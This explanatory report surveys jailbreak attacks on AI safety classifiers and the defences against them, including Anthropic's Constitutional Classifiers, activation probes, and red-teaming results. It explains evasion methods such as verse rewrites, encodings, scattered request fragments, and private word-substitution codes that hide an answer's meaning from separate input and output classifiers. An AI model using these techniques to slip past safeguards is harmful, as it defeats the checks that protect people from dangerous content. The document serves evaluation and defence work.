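The study used only 100 harmful prompts, so each percentage point is a single prompt. The prompts were also blatant, and subtler ones would probably be harder to detect. But the study didn't check whether a guarded model would have answered the altered prompts, so the figures overstate how many disguised requests would have succeeded.

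### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers on harmful requests rewritten as poems. They measured how the models answered, not whether a separate classifier flagged the poems. The providers' default safety settings were on, so filters may have contributed to some refusals, but the results mainly concern the models' own training.

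Twenty harmful requests hand-written as poems in English and Italian got an unsafe answer 62% of the time on average. The rate was about 43% for 1,200 standard harmful prompts that a language model had turned into verse. The largest increase over the prose versions is given as 18 times in the paper's abstract but three times in its introduction, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave harmful instructions or merely went along with the request. Under a rule against helping people make lemonade, for example, a verse about squeezing fruit could count as unsafe even if nobody could make lemonade from it. The success rates are therefore probably higher than the share of answers a misuser could use.

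The closest evidence for classifiers comes from Bassani and Sanchez, who tested veiled wording, and Kramár and colleagues, who tested narrative rewrites. In the second study, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of the rewritten attacks as the ten-token probe did, although the two performed equally well on the original wording.

### What a disguise costs the user

In Anthropic's test, disguised wording reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% under one scheme and 32.3% under another. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first scheme and about 15% under the second.

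The loss of accuracy grows when a task needs several correct answers in a row. If the lemonade recipe depended on five facts, and the model got each right independently at the rates above, the whole recipe would be right 22% of the time in plain form, 3% under the milder disguise and 0.4% under the harsher one. Multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to such tasks, and a user can ask again and compare answers. But the errors are still a serious problem for a misuser who can't recognise a wrong answer.

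The gap between the two schemes matters because a user can choose the disguise with the smallest loss, and two schemes are too few to show how small that loss can get.

Ideally, a test would measure both how often the classifier misses each disguise and how much the disguise degrades the guarded model's answers. A typo probably degrades them very little, whereas a cipher may degrade them a lot. If so, the 20% of misspelled prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed in the worst case may be a bigger problem than the 74% of enciphered ones.

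### Cleaning up the text

The simplest defence is text normalisation, which converts a message to a standard form before the classifier reads it. Software can replace look-alike characters, delete invisible ones, join spaced-out letters, correct spelling and decode common encodings. All the misspellings in the first table would become "lemonade", and so would "yrzbanqr" if the software tried the right code. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that normalisation could reduce the problem with typos, but they didn't test it.

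Each of these steps removes a distinction that some harmless text depends on. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine what the program does. Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble garbles a message in Russian. Spelling correction can change the meaning of dialect. A Scots speaker who asks "Whit wey dae lemons tak sae lang tae ripen?" wants to know why lemons take so long to ripen, but a spelling checker might turn "tae" into "tea", making the question seem to be about a lemon drink.

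An operator can limit the damage by running the classifier on both the original and the cleaned text, and flagging the message if the classifier flags either one. This doubles the computation. If each version has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can reach 0.2%. The extra false alarms will fall mostly on people whose normal writing changes a lot when cleaned.

Cleaning up characters doesn't remove metaphor, but a language model can rewrite the message. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that translates, reformats or paraphrases a prompt before the guarded model answers. A paraphrase might turn the poem about the sun-coloured fruit into a plain request for lemonade, which the model's refusal training covers. Because the guarded model receives only the rewritten prompt, a disguise that depends on exact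 wording may stop working.

The drawback is that every mistake in the rewriting affects the answer. In one example, a user asks for a poem in four labelled sections about missed classes. The translation and the paraphrase keep the labelling instruction, but the reformatted version drops it, and the resulting poem opens without a label. Users who care about the form of a text, such as poets and programmers, would notice such changes most.

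### More robust tokenisation

A developer can change how the classifier splits text into tokens instead of changing the text itself. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small jailbreak detector, which includes a tokenisation fix against inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. In principle, such a fix lets the classifier process "l e m o n a d e" much as it would "lemonade".

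Meta tested the old and new versions on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that it had not used in training. The table shows AUC, recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the time per check.

| Model | AUC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUC, other languages | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.980 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
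| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

Recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5% while the English AUC fell slightly. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no operator would use, so it can hide a large difference at a strict threshold. The improvement can't all come from tokenisation, because the table also reflects other changes by Chennabasappa and colleagues, who enlarged the training data, changed the training objective and narrowed what the model is supposed to detect.

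The fix also does little for the lemonade rule, because Prompt Guard 2 detects only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. A request for a lemonade recipe with spaces between the letters contains no such technique, so the classifier should let it through even if it processes every letter correctly. To block the request, the operator would need similar tokenisation in a classifier that evaluates content.

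Ignoring spaces can also cause mistakes. A classifier that joins all the words together may treat "Please buy a lemon, Ade" as a message about lemonade. Program code often runs words together or splits them in unusual places, and a tokeniser can't always distinguish deceptive spacing from ordinary spacing. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts less well in translated tests than in English, so an operator who chooses it for speed may give users of other languages a less accurate check.

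### Paired examples

Developers can also add disguised text to the training data, but if only the harmful examples are disguised, the classifier can learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Granite Guardian has a 92% false-positive rate on words with digits in them, as one would expect if it had seen such spelling mostly in attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a training set designed to avoid such shortcuts.

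The developers started with a written "constitution" that states what the classifier should flag and which neighbouring uses it should allow. It has 46 policy files with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they wrote a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible and changes only the intent. Under the lemonade rule, a pair might be:

- harmful: "How much lemon juice and sugar go into a litre of lemonade?"
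- harmless: "Why does the lemonade rule mention lemon juice and sugar?"

When a harmful request and its harmless counterpart both contain the word "lemonade", a classifier that flags the word gets the harmless one wrong, so it has to learn to recognize what the user wants. Each harmless counterpart approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and medicine, and may not contain any usable instructions. The full data set has about 1.26 million records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a rule, and 17% are ordinary requests.

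The developers also applied encodings, look-alike characters, unusual spacing and fictional framing to both harmful and harmless records, so that none of these disguises would be evidence of harm by itself. About 210,000 of the records they compiled the data set from have an automatic change such as an encoding, and about 74,000 have a change of framing such as role-play.

This should protect a programmer who pastes encoded data or a novelist who writes about a lemonade stall. But it also removes a crude safeguard, because if half the undecodable messages in training were harmless, the classifier can't use appearance to judge a message it can't decode. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the training aims to cover common disguises, not to teach arbitrary decoding. For other disguises, an operator needs a separate rule, such as asking the user to resend the message in plain text.

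On seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 90.9, and the 4-billion-parameter version had 92.1. The best competing guard, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, had 87.0. These are the developers' own results, and they don't separate disguised prompts from plain ones, so they can't show how much the altered training examples helped.

The report gives inconsistent error rates for the larger model. In one table, its false-positive rate is 4.7% and its miss rate is 7.7%, so it catches more harmful prompts than the smaller model, whose rates are 4.3% and 9.5%. In another table, the larger model's rates are 3.5% and 9.6%, which would mean its improvement is in raising fewer false alarms.

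The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's errors against their own constitution. They concluded that 77% of the supposedly missed harmful prompts were harmless prompts mislabeled in the benchmark, such as a request for "a plan for world domination". With corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate would fall from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers were judging their own classifier, but they accepted 97% of the false positives they reviewed as genuine errors.

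### Languages on both sides of the line

Training against one disguise can cause false alarms elsewhere, as happened with an early version of the classifier. To help it recognise harmful requests in other languages, the developers had translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. For the released version, the developers translated both the harmful examples and their harmless counterparts into 46 languages besides English.

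*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the result as balanced about one to one in each language, but its own breakdown of the data doesn't match. The table lists the harmful share of the data alongside the smaller model's error rates on multilingual tests.

| Language group | Harmful share of the data | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
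| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

For most language groups, the false-positive rate is close to the English rate on the same multilingual test. The report's text makes them look worse by comparing them with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from the seven English benchmarks. The Indic and Southeast Asian rates are high by either comparison, with about two in three harmless prompts flagged. The larger model does only a little better, at 60.7% and 52.6%.

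The two high rates may each describe a single language. The published averages exactly match an equal weighting of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test that the developers also used. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. If the figures come from that test, they don't measure how the classifier treats Tamil, Burmese or any of the seven African languages in the training data.

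The developers attribute the false positives to limited training data, and say that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples. This contradicts the table, in which Chinese, Japanese and Korean have the smallest share and a false-positive rate close to that of English. A shortage of harmful examples would also be expected to make a classifier miss harmful text rather than flag harmless text. The cause remains unclear, but a Hindi speaker who asks about growing lemons has a good chance of being refused.

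It is also unclear how well the classifier handles sentences that mix languages, as many bilingual people's do. Every translated training record is in a single language, and the developers say that mixed-language attacks are only partly covered. The same gap could just as easily cause false alarms on harmless mixed-language messages.

### Classifiers that reason before judging

A classifier has to infer what a disguised request means, and it can do more of this if it writes out some reasoning first. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new classifier and compares several that reason this way. One of these, SelfDefend, is a prompted language model with two versions. One version looks directly for a part of the message that breaks a rule, while the other starts by summarising what the user wants.

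| | Looks for a violation | Summarises the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit harmful requests allowed | 57.8% | 14.8% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali allowed | 73.3% | 57.3% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | 21.0% | 8.8% |
| Time per check | 1.7 s | 5.4 s |

Summarising the intent reduced both kinds of error. "The user wants to know how to make a drink from lemons, sugar and water" is easier to judge than a poem making the same request. A summary also shows when a poem only describes a lemon tree, so the classifier allows it. The benefit was much smaller in Bengali, where the model may not have understood the request well enough to summarise it.

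GuardReasoner, a fine-tuned classifier that reasons at length, allowed 36% of the implicit requests and 34% of the Bengali ones, while Llama Guard allowed 84% and 95%. But on Zhang and colleagues' hardware, GuardReasoner took 11.9 seconds per prompt, longer than most users would wait for an answer to begin. It also flagged 9.6% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 5.4% for Llama Guard. A classifier that looks for hidden meanings will sometimes infer one that isn't there, which can easily happen with poetry. Neither classifier flagged any of the 164 harmless programming tasks, so code written in its normal form seems to cause few false alarms.

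SelfGrader tries to get some of the benefit of inference without the delay. It asks a language model to grade a message from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. Instead of waiting for a written answer, it reads the probability that the model gives each number and calculates the average grade. With *m* as the malicious grade and *b* as the benign grade, the score is

½*m* + ½(100 − *b*)

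and the system blocks anything above 50. If a disguised lemonade request gets 70 for malice and 40 for harmlessness, its score is 65 and the system blocks it. The prompt includes example messages with grades, which turn out to be essential. Without them, 70.3% of the jailbreak prompts got through, compared with 2.5% with them. The second grade keeps false alarms down, and leaving it out raised the false-positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%.

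Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on broken-up tokens by inserting emoji into the words of six sets of jailbreak prompts. They report that the emoji did not weaken SelfGrader, since the average share of prompts that got through fell from 2.5% to 2.2%. That average weights each set equally, although the sets range from 100 to 1,000 prompts. The last row of the table weights each prompt equally instead.

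| Prompts | SelfGrader, normal | SelfGrader, with emoji | Llama Guard, normal | Llama Guard, with emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks | 1.3% | 9.1% | 56.2% | 62.4% |
| 315 requests in Bengali | 11.7% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| 900 others | 0.2% | 0.4% | 85.3% | 97.6% |
| All 2,215 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 82.0% |

By this count, the emoji nearly doubled the number of prompts that got past SelfGrader, from 52 to 95, though SelfGrader still did far better than Llama Guard. The improvement in Bengali is harder to interpret. Emoji are unlikely to make Bengali easier to understand, so the model may have graded the broken-up text as suspicious. If so, a harmless Bengali message full of emoji could also be flagged. The tests of false positives don't show whether this happens, because they used ordinary instructions, arithmetic, code and alarming but harmless prompts, all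 in their normal form.

By default, SelfGrader uses the guarded model itself as the grader, in a separate run. This removes much of the gap that obfuscated phrasing exploits, because the grader can read every language and code that the guarded model can. But a grader can still misjudge a request it can read, and a larger model isn't necessarily a better grader. With Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, SelfGrader stopped every prompt in the six sets. With Vicuna, an older model with 13 billion parameters, it allowed 55% of the hand-written jailbreaks and 37% of the Bengali requests. Vicuna's tokeniser restricted it to grades from 0 to 9, which may explain part of the difference.

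## Constitutional Classifiers and the joint reading of prompt and answer

A user can give the guarded model a code to answer in, so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt. Anthropic found this weakness in its guardrail, Constitutional Classifiers, and replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with an exchange classifier, which judges the two together. Two papers, from January 2025 and January 2026, describe the change and report how successful red-teamers (people authorised to try to break a system) were against each version.

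### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's constitution, like the one behind *HaloGuard 1.0*, lists in plain English what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Anthropic's announcement of the method gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Under the lemonade rule, the constitution might block quantities and mixing instructions but allow the history of lemonade stands, the price of lemons and ways to get lemonade out of a shirt.

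In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues use these rules to generate training examples with a language model that was not trained to refuse requests. The model writes and answers questions on every topic in both lists, and a filter removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add harmless text from contractors.

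When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand, but it still has to retrain the classifiers. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, detection generally improved with more examples, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers.

### One classifier for prompts, another for answers

The 2025 system has an input classifier that reads only the prompt and an output classifier that reads only the answer. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. The output classifier therefore has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. For example, an answer that begins "Squeeze five lemons" could be a recipe for lemonade or a tip for cleaning a kettle.

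When the output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already received the first part. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this reveals harmful content, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 1.17% the answer had already revealed something harmful before the classifier stopped it. Software errors can make this worse. During one round of red-teaming, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after a flag, and one participant's apparently complete success depended on it.

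The two classifiers stopped far more attacks than the guarded model's own refusals did. On a sample of red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many red-teamers had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model's answer didn't count as harmful.

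### Red-teaming the 2025 system

Anthropic measures success mainly by whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. It reasons that making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and that someone without expertise needs good answers about nearly all of them.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer a 50% chance. Their most successful red-teamer got full detail on 60% of the questions, and they generously assume half detail on the rest, which gives an average of 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million with the guarded one. Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The model assumes that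 the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again, so the 50-step figure probably exaggerates the protection.

The first red-teaming programme tested a prototype. Anthropic gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all of them. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine met that standard on more than six questions. When full detail was required, no report met the standard on more than five.

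Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by this target. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. The results partly support him, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest, and an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

But some of these partial successes may not have been very harmful. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected details, and in the best reports, participants mostly exploited this grading. They reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or got answers that scored points simply because they were very long.

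The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use. Its good record shows that a very strict pair of classifiers is hard to get past.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline one. The successful methods included obfuscated phrasing such as encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words.

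Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone actually misusing the model would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack.

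### What the improved version cost

Sharma and colleagues built a version of the classifiers for regular use from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

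It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The figure depends heavily on how much the rules forbid. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules on weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

### Two ways past separate classifiers

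In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past a system with separate input and output classifiers.

In the first, the user breaks a harmful request into fragments, scatters them through harmless text and has the guarded model reassemble them. Under the lemonade rule, the words of the request might be spread over the chapters of a gardening manual. Checking the manual in pieces would not help much, because no piece contains the whole request. This differs from noise flooding, where the request appears whole somewhere in the text, and from split intent, because everything arrives in one message and the model answers the complete question.

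In the second, the user has the guarded model disguise its answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to call lemons "pebbles" and sugar "sand". An answer that recommends adding a cup of sand to the juice of five pebbles is odd, but it contains nothing about lemonade. Some disguises, such as common encodings, can be decoded from the answer alone, but a private code like this one can't, because only the prompt explains it.

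Both kinds of attack usually make the guarded model's answers less accurate, as the tests on GPQA Diamond showed.

### Why the pair contains more than its parts

The pebble code shows what separate classifiers can't do, however good each one is.

| Prompt | Answer | Breaks the lemonade rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces the code | Mix sand with the juice of five pebbles | Yes |
| Introduces the code | A children's story about pebbles on a beach | No |
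| Asks for ideas for a fantasy novel | Mix sand with the juice of five pebbles | No |

A system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers blocks an exchange if either classifier raises a flag. To block the first exchange, either the input classifier must flag the prompt that introduces the code, which also blocks the second exchange, or the output classifier must flag the answer, which also blocks the third. No choice of thresholds can therefore block only the first exchange. An exchange classifier can do this because its verdict can depend on the combination of prompt and answer.

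Sharma and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem and trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. This catches misuse, but it also blocks prompts from people who invent codes for puzzles and games.

Another reason fragmented requests become easier to detect is that the guarded model has to assemble the pieces before it can answer, and traces of this often appear in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that many of these attacks became detectable once the model had begun to respond. An exchange classifier can connect those traces with the fragments in the prompt.

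Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made the change by running their input classifier on the prompt plus whatever the guarded model had written of its answer so far, rather than by training a new kind of classifier. The classifier stores its computation on the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess it with every new batch of tokens. The guardrail still needed 50% more computation than the old system, because the old system used a smaller model to check the answers.

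Red-teamers tested both arrangements with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in about 226,000 queries to the one with an exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two also worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

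### Making the check affordable

To reduce this computation, Anthropic next arranged its exchange classifiers in a two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

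Since the first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear activation probe, which only multiplies the guarded model's internal states by learned weights and adds the results. For one of Google's open Gemma models, they estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

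### Training a probe on unfinished answers

The probe must score every token, but each training exchange has only one label. This causes trouble when a harmful answer begins harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same history of lemonade stands, but one continues with a recipe and the other with advice on permits. The first exchange is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless". Ordinary training would pull the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it breaks the rule.

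Cunningham and colleagues solve this with smoothed scores and a weighted loss. If *z*ₜ is the probe's raw score at token *t*, and *y* is the label of the exchange, then

- smoothed score: *z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16
- weight of token *t*: *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)
- loss: Σₜ *w*ₜ × penalty(*y*, *z̄*ₜ)

The penalty is the standard one for training classifiers and grows as the score moves away from the label. The temperature τ is 1, so tokens that the probe scores as harmful get much more weight than the others.

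Smoothing keeps a stray token from triggering a flag, and the ten-token average in Kramár and colleagues' probe for Gemini does the same. In live use, Anthropic replaces the sixteen-token average with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

The weights deal with the shared opening. The table shows the exchange that ends in a recipe, simplified to one score for each part.

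| Part of the answer | Smoothed score | Penalty | Weight | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of lemonade stands | −4 | 4.02 | 0.03% | 0.001 |
| Recipe | +4 | 0.02 | 99.97% | 0.018 |

The weights let the probe score the opening at −4 with almost no penalty. Without them, almost the entire penalty would come from the opening, and training would push its score up. In a harmless exchange, a passage that scored +4 would get nearly all the weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

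Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. A probe that used all the layers of the guarded model did better than one that used only a few, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It outperformed the small first-stage classifier and did nearly as well as the larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so much of the harm from using it alone would fall on students and researchers.

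They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens for this test, so the results don't show how well the probe works on much longer inputs, where Kramár and colleagues saw some designs fail.

### Two detectors with different mistakes

The best results came from averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's. Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 5% of attacks independently, both miss only 0.25%, whereas a second detector that misses the same 5% as the first adds nothing.

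Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. This may be because the probe uses the guarded model's own interpretation of a disguised request, while a separate classifier has to interpret the request again with a smaller model. Anthropic says in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final answer. The test on 7,000 exchanges is weak evidence for that, because the red-teamers wrote those attacks against earlier systems, not this probe. Cunningham and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best weighting for each pair, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

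In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a Haiku classifier. The verdict then depends on

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero. If a poem about a sun-coloured fruit gets +3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, its final score is +1.2 and the system blocks it. If the classifier's score is instead −4, indicating high confidence that the poem is harmless, the final score is −0.15 and the poem passes. The classifier can thus offset some of the probe's false alarms, whereas a system that blocked everything either one flagged would produce the false alarms of both.

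Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment that recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design. The table gives computing cost relative to that version.

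| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The clearest result is that the final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier.

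How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final system. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, with rules about chemical weapons only and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guarded model. The 0.073% in the table is the share of production queries that the older design refused when Anthropic rebuilt it with broader rules to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but more than either of the two systems in between. Even these differences are uncertain, because Anthropic measured the earlier rates in each system's first week of service and the final system's rate during the month of shadow deployment.

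### How much the red-teaming can show

In the last column of the table, the final system appears almost four times as hard to break as the first, but the rates are based on very few discoveries. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for a Poisson process, the standard model for counting rare events.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
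|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, the 14 discoveries would still split at least this unevenly in the last system's favour about 15% of the time. One more discovery in the final round would have doubled its rate to 0.010, which is higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems.

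The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. The three systems that judge prompt and answer together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in that direction between 4% and 5% of the time.

These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, which makes the results look more certain than they are. One red-teamer may send thousands of queries while working on a single idea, and a discovery by a talented participant tends to lead to more discoveries.

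The conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their grading lists, which should have made attacks easier. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. The guarded models changed too, and a newer model might refuse more requests on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because the 2025 tests had shown that most of the protection came from the classifiers. Those tests used an older model, though, so Sonnet 4.5's own refusals may still have contributed.

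The time it took to find a vulnerability is no better as a measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery against the final system took 30 hours, longer than against any other system. But that was the only discovery against the final system, and when a system has 13, at least one is likely to have come early.

### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty programme

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but the history of the two-stage cascade is a reason to be cautious about that result. An earlier abstract of Cunningham and colleagues' paper called the cascade production-grade and reported that, in over 560,000 queries, no attack had got answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. The later version repeats this result but adds in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme had found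 universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort.

By the usual statistical rule, no successes in 569,000 attempts would put the success rate below about one in 190,000. That figure applies only to attempts like those in the programme, so the experts' success doesn't contradict it. A small team with more skill, time or resources can be a far greater threat than one would expect from its number of queries.

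The final system faced about a third as many queries as the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for red-teaming various versions, but they give no separate results for expert attacks on the final version. Until such results exist, it is safer to conclude that Anthropic made its guardrail much cheaper to run without making it noticeably easier to break.

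### Classifiers in current releases

The same arrangement now covers computer security as well as weapons. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 for dangerous cyber requests and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier.

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the subject of the content, while Anthropic's looks for harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's 2025 documentation for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier decides whether the content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a more compute-intensive one then judges the relevant cases. Because the first classifier's decision doesn't depend on the user's intent, polite or technical wording gives an evader little advantage. But it sends a great many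 innocent questions to the second classifier, and a code that hides the subject could still get past it.

Anthropic also varies the strictness of its safeguards by user. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted people and organisations. Under the lemonade rule, a licensed café could get the recipe but an anonymous visitor couldn't. This arrangement helps the security testers and biologists who suffer most from false alarms, provided they can pass the vetting.

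Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms for Fable, whose classifiers still block some harmless and borderline cybersecurity requests as a safety margin. They made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a similar margin, which the company described as temporary while it works on the false-positive rate. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. That severity rating differs from the 2026 paper's measure of high-risk vulnerabilities, so these results can't be added to the comparison of the four systems.

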